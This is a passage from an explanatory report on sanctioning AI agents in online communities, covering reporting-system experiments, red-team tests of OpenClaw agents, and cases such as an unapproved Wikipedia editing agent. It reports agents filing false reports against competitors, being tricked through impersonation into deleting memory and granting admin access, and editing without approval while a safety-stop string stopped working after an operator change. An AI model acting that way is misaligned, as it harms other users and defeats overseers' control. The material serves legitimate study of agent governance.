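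The agents competed in three simulated settings. In the first, they advertised products on social media and earned a point for each simulated user, out of 64, who liked their post best. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and simulated users picked the winner. In the third, agents fished a lake with 3,000 fish, and each could catch up to 100 per round. If twenty agents all took the maximum, 1,000 fish would be left. These would grow back to 1,200, and taking the maximum again would empty the lake. The lake can sustain a total catch of about 225 per round, or 11 fish per agent. The rules came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising standards and a United Nations code for fisheries.

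Half the agents in each run were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by fine-tuning finished models, or training them further, on examples of bad advice and insecure code. They made others with prompts, the mildest of which was an instruction to win at all costs and the harshest an instruction to get competitors removed by reporting them.

Any agent could report any other for breaking a rule. Under the simplest system, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the run and ended its earnings. In the advertising and chatbot settings, fine-tuned bad agents exploited this, and the platform lost good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. One agent, whose fine-tuning had not involved reporting or advertising, reasoned that it would report Agent 58 "because their product seems to be a direct competitor to mine".

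At the lake, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that these agents were also acting out of self-interest, since removing a greedy competitor saves fish, whereas removing any competitor helps in a contest for votes. Agents told to win at all costs did not single out greedy competitors, and their false reports removed most of the lake's agents within three rounds.

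In early trials, the chatbots rarely considered reporting an opponent, even when its answer was clearly harmful, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder about reporting to every agent's prompt. The good agents in the prompted runs also had instructions to report violations. A real community would have to encourage honest reporting in a similar way, which would encourage dishonest reporting too.

### Making false reports expensive

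One improvement is to check reports before acting on them. In Checked, a small language model reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation. But false reporters face no penalty, so they can keep trying. Backfire also removes false reporters, but it treats an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie.

RepVote instead gives each agent a reputation for accurate reporting. If *v* of its reports have proved valid and *f* false, its reputation is

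(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3. The platform adds up the reputations of everyone who reports an agent and runs a check when the total reaches 2/3, so a single report from a newcomer is enough. An agent with 10 valid and 20 false reports still has a reputation of 0.36, and two of its reports can trigger a check. It can keep triggering checks indefinitely by mixing true reports with false ones.

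EscRepVote closes this loophole by penalizing each false report more heavily than the last. It replaces *f* with *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*). With *k* = 3, the same agent's reputation falls to 0.02. The agent can still take part in the competition, but it would take 36 of its reports to trigger a check.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each system by how well it removed violators while sparing the others. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The table compares the fine-tuned bad agents with those explicitly told to abuse reporting.

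| System | Advertising, fine-tuned | Advertising, told to abuse | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Chatbots, told to abuse | Lake, fine-tuned | Lake, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
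| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

Backfire does best against agents that constantly file false reports, because they soon get themselves removed. Against the fine-tuned chatbots it does worse than chance, since it also removes honest agents that make mistakes or whose accurate reports the checking model wrongly rejects. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations that Ye and Steinhardt tested, and its lowest score was 1.77, so it would be the safest choice for a platform that does not know what kind of offender to expect. In 8 of the 12 combinations, it also needed less checking than Checked did.

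These scores depend on another language model, which judged after each run which agents had broken a rule. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81–89% of agents and tended to miss violations. An agent counts as a violator only if it broke a rule during the run. An agent removed in the first round after a false report therefore counts as innocent, even if it would have broken a rule in the second. Some removals that look unfair may thus have prevented violations.

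### Removal is not reform

Ye and Steinhardt present enforcement as a way to shape agents' behaviour, but these scores measure exclusion. A removed agent never acts again, so it cannot improve. The remaining agents see a list of those banned, which might deter them. The scores cannot show whether it does, because they classify an agent by whether it ever broke a rule and do not compare its conduct before and after another agent's ban.

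The clearest change in behaviour came from training, before any penalty. Agents fine-tuned to behave badly broke far more rules than agents fine-tuned on good advice and secure code, and they filed more false reports as the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 20,000. A community has no influence over this training and can only respond to the agents once they arrive.

EscRepVote works even if agents learn nothing from it. Agents do not find out whether the platform accepted their reports, so one with a ruined reputation may go on filing false reports that nobody investigates. The method would therefore suit an agent that forgets everything between rounds, as long as the platform can recognise its account.

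It would not suit an agent that can get a new account. In the example above, a fresh account would raise the false reporter's standing from 0.02 to 0.67, and the platform would again investigate every agent it accused. The platform could instead start newcomers at 0.25, so that three of them would have to report an agent to trigger a check. Honest newcomers would then find it harder to get their reports investigated, a burden much like the dues newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's game, and an operator with three accounts could still trigger a check alone.

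An agent could also build up a good record before filing false reports. After 100 valid reports, it could file five false ones under EscRepVote, or 49 under RepVote, and still have a better reputation than a newcomer. Ye and Steinhardt analyse agents that lie at a constant rate, and their runs may have been too short for an agent to build up such a record. They also acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might attack the checking model directly. Adding competitors did not lead to more false reports, but they note that this may only be because current models are not yet sophisticated enough to adjust their strategy.

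### An agent that apologised too much

Rebuking an agent, unlike removing it, requires the agent to respond. In February 2026, for *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents kept their names, Discord accounts and memory files, and could edit those files.

One agent, Ash, published a report on its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, told Ash that he was extremely upset. His complaint was fair, because the report had breached his privacy. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name or the whole list.

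Alex was testing how far guilt would push the agent, Ash, and he rejected every offer as insufficient. Ash showed him the full document, then deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory file and daily notes. When he demanded that it delete the entire memory file, it first offered to do so and then refused. Finally, he told it to leave the server. Ash agreed and stopped helping other users, who had nothing to do with the dispute.

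Ash could not leave, because only an administrator could remove it. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but then answered the next message. It had also said that the record was gone, but another researcher found that it still knew who Alex was, because the current session contained the earlier conversation. Ash explained this correctly, but by then the explanation looked like an excuse, and Alex used it to demand more.

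Ash's owner ended the episode with one message, telling the agent that the server was Ash's and that it could kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay. The owner could easily cancel a promise that others had spent more than an hour pressing Ash to make, so a community that wants a lasting concession needs the owner's agreement.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the escalation to training that makes models helpful and responsive to distress. If so, the same responsiveness that helps an agent accept justified rebukes also makes it vulnerable to unjustified ones. MJ Rathbun had responded to a rejection by storing a grievance, whereas Ash gave up parts of its memory. Neither response was proportionate. Deleting Ash's whole file, as demanded, would also have destroyed any note about asking for consent next time.

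Shapira and colleagues ran this single, deliberate test to show what can go wrong, not to estimate how often it does. But a malicious critic could repeat it without technical skill. Communities could limit the damage by stating what an agent has to fix and then declaring the matter closed, and by referring larger demands to its owner.

### Distrust and bans in an agent's memory

A researcher also tricked the same agent, Ash, into punishing others. He persuaded it to write a "constitution" for its server with him and to save a link to the document in its memory file. The document stayed on a website where he could edit it, and he later added a list of banned members with invented reasons such as violence. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server, including members of the research team. The memory file preserved a community rule from one session to the next,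 but the rule came from someone who should not have been setting it.

In another test, a researcher repeatedly asked an agent, Ash, for private information until it became suspicious and refused to cooperate. He changed his display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris, but Ash noticed that the account number was still the same. He then opened a new private channel under the name Chris, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. There it followed his instructions to delete its memory files and give him administrative access. The researcher escaped the sanction of Ash's distrust simply by starting a new conversation, but a ban on his account number would have applied there too.

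In a later test, another researcher posed as the owner in the same way and had Ash warn its contacts about a supposedly dangerous person. Ash emailed its whole mailing list, and within minutes several recipients were asking about the message. False warnings can spread as fast as true ones, which is one reason Ye and Steinhardt's platform tracks who has lied before.

### Records that later agents do not read

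Agents in the AI Village keep their names and memory files for much longer. The Village is a public project in which agents built on different companies' models share a group chat and work towards common goals, such as raising money for charity. It began with four agents and has grown to 27. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes what Kozobarich saw there as an outside observer. The project has no control groups, so her examples show problems that can occur but not how common they are.

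After every 40 actions, a Village agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when the file gets too long. This process preserves conclusions better than the reasons or doubts behind them, so a note that an issue "has been resolved" may stay in the file after any evidence for it has been dropped.

A summary can also distort criticism. The agents once built an online tool for checking benefits eligibility and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, probably an automatic one. The agents recorded it as proof that the tool was useful, and eventually told other people that Heifer's teams were using it to check more than 100 million potential recipients. On another occasion, they spent a day searching for a document that did not exist. They took humans' corrections as an attempt to deceive them, and a history of the Village later praised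 them for trusting "their collective experience over official pronouncements".

An unfair penalty can survive in the same way. In a game where any agent might be a saboteur, the others voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had technical problems. An administrator explained the next day that the problems had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them noted in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Anyone relying on that note later would distrust Claude Code for something it had not done.

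Good records often have no effect. Village agents write guides for newcomers but do not point newcomers to them. They write up lessons but do not go back to them, and then learn the same lessons again. They can now search the Village's history, but Kozobarich finds that consulting it has not become part of how they work. If a project adds an agent to a public list of offenders, other agents may not look at the list, and neither may the offender.

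The same problem affects agents that replace each other. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents live on a grid, search for food and die when their energy or allotted time runs out. Each can pass a short note to itself from one step to the next, and its offspring inherit its personality traits with small changes. Agents can also leave notes on the grid that outlast them, and the text appears in the prompt of another agent standing on the same square as the note.

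Kozobarich reports that information became more stable across agents when they read, changed and combined these notes. Notes that later agents left unused did little to create a shared memory, even though they outlasted the agents that wrote them. Having lasting contribution rules was likewise not enough for Yang and colleagues' coding agents, which rarely opened them.

*TerraLingua* also contains something close to a fine, because agents can take energy from each other. In one exchange, an agent called being11 repeatedly took energy from being14. Being14 took some back and warned that it would defend itself. Being11 then wrote a log of the thefts and announced that it was moving north to avoid conflict. This looks like deterrence, but it is one exchange among thousands of steps. Both agents were also still alive and remembered the dispute, so the exchange does not show whether being11's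 offspring would have known to leave being14 alone.

### The comparison still to be made

None of these experiments punished an agent, erased its memory and then measured whether it repeated the offence, and none brought a punished agent back under a new name. *TerraLingua* replaces its agents as part of their life cycle, not to test a sanction. Ye and Steinhardt leave populations that change during a run for future work.

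A direct test could take agents that have just been penalized for breaking a rule and vary whether they keep their name, their memory of the penalty, both or neither. The researchers would then count violations in the next session and record how other members treated each agent. To distinguish learning from punishment from simply being reminded of the rule, they would also need a group of agents that had never been punished but had the rule in their instructions. If that group behaved as well as the agents that remembered a penalty, there would be little reason to punish agents to teach them.

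## Community rules that make a person answer for an agent

A community that cannot tell whether an agent learns from penalties can penalize a person instead. Matplotlib's human-in-the-loop rule was meant to do this, but the agent MJ Rathbun arrived without a human, and nobody in the project knew whom to ask. Other communities require operators to identify themselves in advance, or make accounts hard enough to replace that their owners want to keep them. Their rules differ mainly in whom a penalty reaches and how hard the penalty is to avoid.

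### Wikipedia's licence for bots

Programs were editing Wikipedia long before language models could. The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy requires approval for any program that edits without a person deciding on each change. The operator files a request stating exactly what the bot will do. A group of technically experienced volunteers then usually allows a short trial, during which the operator reviews the edits and fixes any mistakes. Applicants should already be editors in good standing who know the kind of task they want to automate.

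The bot needs its own account, usually with "Bot" at the end of the name, and its user page must prominently identify the operator's account. The operator is responsible for everything the bot does. They should not use the bot's account to answer messages about it, so that complaints reach the person who can change the bot. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, told the agent to handle its own correspondence.

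Any Wikipedia administrator may block an unapproved bot immediately. The policy recommends a soft block, which lets the operator keep editing from another account. The policy also mentions "possible sanctions for the operator", which have to go through the ordinary dispute process. If an operator loses administrator powers for misconduct, any bot they run with those powers automatically loses them too.

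The operator can stay pseudonymous as long as their main account is known, because its years of edits and good standing are worth protecting. These serve as a stake without anyone having to lock up money. The threat of losing that standing means little to someone who has never edited Wikipedia, which is a good reason to ask applicants for an editing record first.

The policy also offers a practical answer to the granularity problem that Hu and colleagues left open. Small changes to a bot don't need new approval, but completely new tasks usually do. This works well for a program that can only do what its code provides for, such as archiving old discussions. An agent told to improve articles isn't limited in this way, and replacing its model could change its edits a great deal without changing its task.

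### TomWikiAssist edits without approval

In early March 2026 an account named TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. The fullest account is *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about the site. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent replied that it was built with Claude and OpenClaw. It added a note to its user page saying that it took responsibility for checking its own sources, which left Wikipedia with nobody to hold responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*, the agent admitted that it had not applied for approval and said that going ahead anyway was a plausible interpretation of the rules.

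One editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety stop in Claude models, and the agent stopped posting. An administrator then blocked the account. Less than a week later, the administrator used the account's talk page, which blocked users can normally still edit, to ask what the account had been for. The agent answered at length and named its operator. Another editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. The agent wrote a complaint about that editor's conduct and asked other people to file it formally, since the block prevented it from doing so. Wikipedia then removed its access to the talk page as well.

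The block kept the account out, and the agent called it fair in its own post, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026). It also observed that talk pages and appeals presuppose someone "who persists across sessions". But like MJ Rathbun, it still had a blog, and it complained there and on Moltbook about the editors who had questioned it.

Reaching the operator was harder. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing who its editors are, so the agent had given editors a name they could neither verify nor easily use. One editor asked the agent for the man's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, and it refused. The editor then emailed the agent's account to ask "Is this Bryan?", and the agent said it did not reply. Under the bot policy, the agent's user page would have listed the operator's own account from the start, and editors could have written to him there.

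The operator may have been following events anyway. The editor whose second attempt had failed found from the agent's public code that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. If that change caused the failure, the community's pressure reached the one person who could correct the agent, and he responded by making it harder to stop. The Wikipedian relays this finding from the editor and got no reply from the person it believed to be the operator.

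Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), citing an interview with the news site 404 Media, identifies the agent's operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial company. Jacobs had thought the agent could fill gaps in Wikipedia. He called the ban an overreaction and objected to the stop string and to the attempts to find out who he was. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the complaints on its blog may have been partly his idea. Neither Gizmodo nor The Wikipedian reports any penalty for Jacobs.

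On 20 March, Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with narrow exceptions. According to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, editors approved it by 40 votes to 2, and TomWikiAssist was not the reason for it. The editor who proposed the guideline did have agents in mind. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, quotes him as saying that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". But the guideline concerns what people may add to articles. The bot policy already included a duty to declare an operator, which TomWikiAssist had ignored.

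Ignoring the rules has few consequences until somebody notices. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which disregarded warnings and used residential proxies, services that route traffic through private homes to make it look like an ordinary visitor's. It stopped editing and an administrator blocked it. The Wikipedian points out that an agent can also edit at a human pace, so the speed limits meant for older bots do not catch it. Under the bot policy, it does not matter whether a person or a program made disruptive edits at high speed or on a large scale. Administrators can therefore block such an account without settling what it is, but they still do not know who should answer for it.

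Some operators break such rules because they think the rules don't apply to them. The chat network Libera.Chat forbids bots from joining a channel without permission from the people who run the channel. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept deploying agents that run on OpenClaw and a similar program, Hermes. Several of them sent emails suggesting that they did not think the policy covered their software. Libera.Chat's staff may also ban software that is prone to breaking the rules. Such a ban would still apply after a respawn if staff can recognise the program, but it would also shut out careful operators who use it.

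### A signature on every Linux change

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, deal only with the person who submits a change, not with the agent. Every change needs a "Signed-off-by" line with a name and an email address. The contributor uses this line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under its licence. The kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants forbids agents to add the line, on the grounds that only a human can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the change must review all AI-generated code, sign for it and take full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the tool and the model version.

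The agent then has no standing of its own for the community to take away. If a signed change turns out to be careless, maintainers will distrust the signer, who remembers the rebuke and may want to contribute again. Maintainers also don't have to work out how much of the code the agent wrote. Pearl (2026) mentions in *'Tokens Are Cheap'* that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, announced in October 2026 that he had used Claude Code on the kernel. The rule makes him answerable for that code on the same terms as any other contributor.

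The weakness is that the signature is only text. The kernel project bars anonymous contributions but does not check identity documents, so an agent can sign with a person's name without that person knowing. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested hardly ever opened the file containing a project's rules, so some may sign without having read that they must not. Review provides some protection because changes reach the kernel through maintainers, who add their own sign-off. Maintainers risk their own standing if they forward bad code, so they have a reason to look closely at changes from unknown names.

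Penalties have sometimes extended beyond the person who signed. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, announced that he would reject contributions from the University of Minnesota, where researchers had submitted deliberately flawed changes under invented names for a study. The false names had got past the sign-off rule, but once the link to the university was public, the ban gave the whole institution a reason to act. It also penalized colleagues who had done nothing wrong.

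### Vouching, denouncing and sharing the lists

A signature means more if the maintainers already have reason to trust the name. Vouch, a system that Mitchell Hashimoto published in 2026, records which accounts they trust. Hashimoto also created Ghostty, the project that keeps a public denouncement list. A project using Vouch keeps a plain text file of accounts that trusted members have vouched for or denounced, with a minus sign before each denounced account. Members can add a reason. The project decides who may vouch, what denounced accounts lose, and whether software automatically closes pull requests from accounts that nobody has vouched for.

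Denouncing an account does not stop its operator from returning with a new one. Requiring accounts to be vouched for works better, because the new account can do nothing until its operator has persuaded a trusted member again. How much work this takes depends on what the member requires. If a polite introduction is enough, an agent can write one in seconds. If members want to see a history of useful contributions elsewhere, the operator has to build one for every replacement account, but honest beginners have to build one too. Projects that let only maintainers vouch also avoid Douceur's problem of fake accounts admitting each other.

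Vouch does not establish who answers for an account. A maintainer may vouch for a careful programmer who, a week later, lets an agent use the account. Vouch also sets no penalty for the member who vouched. A project could add one, such as withdrawing the right to vouch from members whose candidates repeatedly cause trouble, but members might then stop vouching for strangers.

Projects can also have Vouch read each other's lists. A denouncement by one maintainer can then protect projects the offender has never visited, but a mistaken one can shut an honest contributor out of all of them. As a made-up example, suppose someone contributes to 20 projects and each has a 1 in 200 chance of wrongly denouncing them. If the projects act separately, a mistake shuts the contributor out of only that project. If all 20 honour every denouncement on each other's lists, the chance of being shut out of all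 of them is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%.

Requiring denouncements from two projects lowers that chance to about 0.5%, but it lets a real offender harm two projects before a third is warned. The lower figure assumes that the second project decided independently. If it copied the first project's entry, the second denouncement adds no information. Corrections also need to spread. When a project withdraws a denouncement, others will notice if they read its current list, but not if they copied the entry into their own.

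Shared approvals have the same weakness. If each of the 20 projects has a 2% chance of vouching for a malicious account, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them will, and an operator can apply to the most lenient first. A project that uses other projects' lists would therefore be better off choosing a few lists it knows, similar to how the asymmetric reputation methods start from members the person asking already trusts.

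### The price of posting on r/opensource

On 24 October 2026 the Reddit forum r/opensource adopted rules for presenting software projects there that work on operators who never identify themselves. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions. The project must be at least a year old and actively maintained, with an open-source licence, an existing community and "subjectively 3+" contributors. The person posting needs a Reddit account at least a year old with significant contributions to the site.

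According to Linux Magazine's *r/opensource Bans AI-Assisted and AI-Related Projects*, temporary bans are only for community members who briefly lose their judgement, for example in a heated argument. Anyone who posts unwanted material such as a language model's output "will never be welcome back". Zorz reports that the moderators also permanently ban people who try to post and then ask for an exception. The moderators estimate that they receive 20 such requests a day.

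The entry conditions make these bans harder to evade, because a banned operator who registers again has to wait a year and contribute elsewhere on Reddit before posting. But an operator can prepare a spare account before the first one is banned, and an agent can build that account's history by writing comments all year. One operator can also easily fake the project's contributors by submitting code under three names.

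Honest people who work alone cannot meet the conditions that way. One Reddit user, bikes-n-math, complained that the rules exclude a package they have maintained for nine years. The package has more than 300 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and uses no AI, but bikes-n-math is its only contributor. Linux Magazine adds that many open-source projects are in the same position. Unlike newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's game, who eventually become veterans, a maintainer who keeps working alone never becomes one under these rules, even after years of good work.

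Mistakes will also be hard to correct. Zorz reports that the moderator who announced the rules acknowledged there is "no 'objective' way" to implement the policy and left removals to the moderators' discretion. This lets moderators catch operators who cheat to meet the formal conditions, but it also produces errors, and someone whose post is wrongly removed risks a permanent ban by asking for an exception. Volunteers who get 20 such requests a day have reason to stop them, although the research on Wikipedia and Reddit suggests that offenders behave better when they consider a penalty fair. Registered nonprofits can skip the minimums for projects and accounts with prior approval, which favours applicants whom moderators can look up.

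Pearl reports that somebody set up a rival forum, r/TrueOpenSource, on the day of the announcement, and that the moderator recommended it to excluded members. This alternative makes the rules less harsh for solo maintainers. It also means that an operator banned from r/opensource loses only one of the places where they can advertise.

| Rule | Whom a penalty reaches | A way around it | What that costs |
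|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's bot policy | The bot's account, and possibly the operator's | Run the agent as an ordinary editor | Nothing until somebody notices |
| Linux sign-off | The person who signed | Sign with an invented name | The name starts without any trust |
| Vouch | The account | Have a new account vouched for | Persuading one trusted member |
| r/opensource | The account that posted | Keep spare accounts and invent contributors | A year's wait, unless prepared in advance |

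The Wikipedia and Linux rules work best when operators identify themselves, because a complaint then reaches someone who can change the agent. Operators who hide escape that part of the rule. Vouch and r/opensource can also keep out hidden operators, but only by making everyone else prove themselves first. A community could combine the two approaches by letting newcomers with a declared and established operator skip most of the probation. This would give operators a reason to declare themselves, whereas TomWikiAssist's disclosure that it was an agent mainly got it blocked sooner.

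### Sanctions that increase step by step

Permanent bans for a first offence are the opposite of the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in successful human communities. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) adapts graduated sanctions to agents that propose entries to a shared knowledge base and review and vote on each other's proposals. Every agent has a fixed identifier and a permanent history that includes its sanctions. Violations lead first to warnings, then to a rate limit, then to suspended privileges and finally to a ban. Abusing the system or secretly coordinating with other agents counts heavily towards a sanction, and false or poor content counts only a little. At the higher levels, the system also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix the problem and restart it.

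Johnson distinguishes two functions of this ladder. It *deters* agents that remember and operators who pay attention, because they can see that the next step will be harsher. It *contains* agents that keep no memory and have an unresponsive operator, by limiting the damage they can do. For example, a hypothetical agent that submits 200 entries a day, 30% of them wrong, would add 60 wrong entries a day if nothing limited it.

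| Step | If the agent or its operator responds | If neither does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The operator fixes the fault | 60 wrong entries a day, as before |
| Limit of 10 entries a day | The operator fixes the fault to have the limit lifted | 3 wrong entries a day |
| Suspension of the right to submit | The operator has to fix the fault before the agent can resume | No entries |
| Ban | The prospect of a ban is a reason to act earlier | No entries from this account |

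A warning alone stops none of an agent's wrong entries, whereas a rate limit stops 95% of them even if the agent does not change. For agents that cannot respond, the early steps only delay the useful ones. Johnson tries to make more agents responsive by letting them and their operators look up their current sanctions, and does not accept ignorance as an excuse. An agent could then learn of a penalty it has forgotten. But the AI Village agents seldom consulted their own records, so the operator would probably have to instruct the agent to check.

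Respawning lets an operator avoid the harsher sanctions. If an agent may commit three violations before the rate limit applies, an operator who replaces the account after every third one only ever receives warnings, and each new account allows three more violations. Johnson's system checks newcomers' entries more closely and does not let newcomers review others' work. This helps, but Johnson concedes that someone could create thousands of agents automatically, and recommends limits on new identities and registration costs for operators. Counting violations per operator would also close the loophole, if the community knew which accounts belonged to the same operator.

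An agent can also make a bad reputation easier to repair by staying inactive. Its reputation is α / (α + β), where α counts good outcomes and β counts bad ones, including sanctions. Both start at 1 and shrink while the agent is inactive. An agent with α = 5 and β = 15 has a reputation of 0.25, and five good outcomes in a row would raise it to 0.40. If the agent first does nothing for 100 rounds, both numbers fall by 63% at the decay rate Johnson uses in simulations. Its reputation is still 0.25, but the same five good outcomes would now raise it to 0.55. An operator with several agents could rest one while using another.

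Johnson treats malfunctions separately. An agent whose errors look random, such as duplicate submissions or badly formatted entries, goes into quarantine. Its votes count for less and its entries wait in a low-priority queue, but it does not move up the ladder of sanctions. Systematic errors, such as always voting against good entries, suggest bad intent and lead to sanctions. The operator can also report a fault, which can put the agent directly into quarantine. A dishonest operator could use this as an excuse, but quarantine has a time limit, after which an unrepaired agent faces the normal sanctions. Punishing Paul, the agent that lost its persona through a software fault, would have been pointless, but a message to its operator would have been useful.

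None of this has been tested with real agents. Johnson simulated 100 agents that followed simple scripts, such as voting honestly, approving everything, or building up trust in order to abuse it. Each of two scenarios was run 30 times for 500 rounds. In the milder scenario, 82.6% of accepted entries were good, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote. In the harsher one, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. The graduated sanctions did not contribute to these results, because no agent committed enough violations to reach even the first level. Switching the sanctions off changed nothing. Johnson suggests that the voting system may already have reduced the influence of bad agents, or that the thresholds were too lenient.

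The results also list 3.3% of honest and malfunctioning agents in the milder scenario, and 6.8% in the harsher one, as wrongly sanctioned at the second level or above. That cannot be right if no agent reached the first. The same percentages appear for the runs without sanctions, so they do not measure penalties the system imposed. Johnson also replayed 202,315 ratings from Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate notes that add context to posts. Those raters were people, and the replay tested the voting method, not the sanctions. Johnson keeps the ladder because of Ostrom's work and the argument for containment, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that it is necessary or effective.

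## Credentials that tie an agent to a person or company

Johnson's sanctions would be harder to escape if a community could count violations per operator, but to do that it would have to know which accounts belong to the same operator. Several research groups have designed credentials that could provide this information. A credential here is a digitally signed statement that a website can check, for example that a real person is behind an account. Tying an agent to something verified in this way is called identity binding. Some designs tie the agent to a company's records, and others to a user's login, an unnamed person or the agent's own configuration. Whether a banned operator can come back depends largely on which of these a design uses.

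### Identifiers with incident records

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an ID for every running instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID is a unique string with attached information, such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that the instance started or that started it. The company that runs the model for users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would issue the ID and send it to any outside service the instance uses.

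In one scenario, a malfunctioning agent, built to recommend things to watch and buy, starts to spam discussion forums. The forums block its ID and report it to the company. After receiving several complaints about the same ID, the company investigates and can shut the agent down and notify the user.

A forum can block an agent's ID, but the block is weak because every new chat gets a new ID. Chan and colleagues want a reloaded session to keep its old ID, but they concede that a user could break the link by copying the old conversation into a new session by hand. They would attach the user's identity only where the stakes are high. A lasting ban therefore depends on the company, which can identify the customer's account and close it if it responds to the complaint.

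Operators can also avoid these companies. Chan and colleagues leave open how people who run agents on their own machines would get IDs, though they suggest an automatic service like the one that issues security certificates to websites. In MJ Rathbun's case, each model provider could have issued an ID for its part of the work, but none could have issued one for the whole agent. For now, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments and would still admit instances without IDs, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also proposes using IDs to act against the particular agent causing harm, but warns that someone could steal an ID.

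### Delegation, step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) starts from the user rather than the agent. Its design extends OpenID Connect, the protocol that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. Suppose Lena wants an agent to fix bugs in open-source projects.

1. *Lena's credential.* Lena logs in to an OpenID provider such as Google. The provider issues a signed ID token, a small piece of data that identifies her to other sites.
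2. *The agent's credential.* She registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token with a unique identifier and, if she likes, a description of what it can and cannot do.
3. *The signed delegation.* Lena signs a third token, which refers to the first two and states what the agent may do. It might allow the agent to open pull requests and comment in three named projects until the end of December.
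4. *The check by the service.* The agent presents its tokens to the site that hosts the projects. The site checks the signatures, the expiry date and the limits, and only then grants access.
5. *Revocation.* The delegation token can include an address where sites look up whether it is still valid. If the agent misbehaves, Lena cancels the delegation there, and every site that looks it up turns the agent away.

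A project cannot cancel Lena's delegation, but the site can refuse it. If the site blocks only the agent's identifier, Lena can register another agent. If it blocks Lena's identifier, the new agent fails at the fourth step, because its delegation must also refer to her ID token.

Lena can get around this ban in minutes by opening another email account, because South and colleagues would accept one as the user's identity, as many apps do today. A delegation from a throwaway address proves that somebody approved the agent, but the project still can't keep that person out.

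The limits in the third token could prevent some misconduct before a ban is needed. South and colleagues consider plain-language limits too ambiguous to enforce by themselves. They would have a language model translate them into formal rules about which files, sites and tools the agent may use, and ask the user to approve the result. Such a rule could keep an agent off a blogging site if the site checks delegations. Asking the user to approve each risky action can fail because people who get too many requests tend to grant them without reading. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent not to ask, might well have approved requests that way too.

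### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing weak logins with a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The holder uses a different pseudonym on each website, and neither the issuer nor the websites can connect these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. A government, for example, could offer one to everyone with a tax number. An AI system could not get one by itself, because enrolment requires something offline, such as an in-person visit or a passport.

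This is close to the once-per-person identifier that Friedman and Resnick recommended, but Adler and colleagues extend it to agents. A holder could use the credential to vouch for an agent, and a site that suspended the holder would stop accepting agents the holder vouched for. The site could also see that the same person is behind several agents without learning who that person is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the same combination against Sybil attacks, but notes that identity checks based on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards are not easy to scale.

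*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) objects that proof of personhood does not carry over to agents, which have no body and cost almost nothing to copy. The objection matters where each agent gets a vote, but to enforce a ban, a community only has to recognise the person behind the agents.

### A banned agent comes back

Suppose Lena keeps one personhood credential on her phone and wants her agent to post on a forum. In a simplified version, the credential contains a secret number that never leaves the phone. The phone combines this number with the forum's name to calculate a result, in this case K7Q. The same inputs always give the same result, but nobody can work out the secret number from it. The phone sends the forum K7Q and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that K7Q comes from a valid credential without revealing the credential. Lena then signs a delegation that lets her agent post as K7Q.

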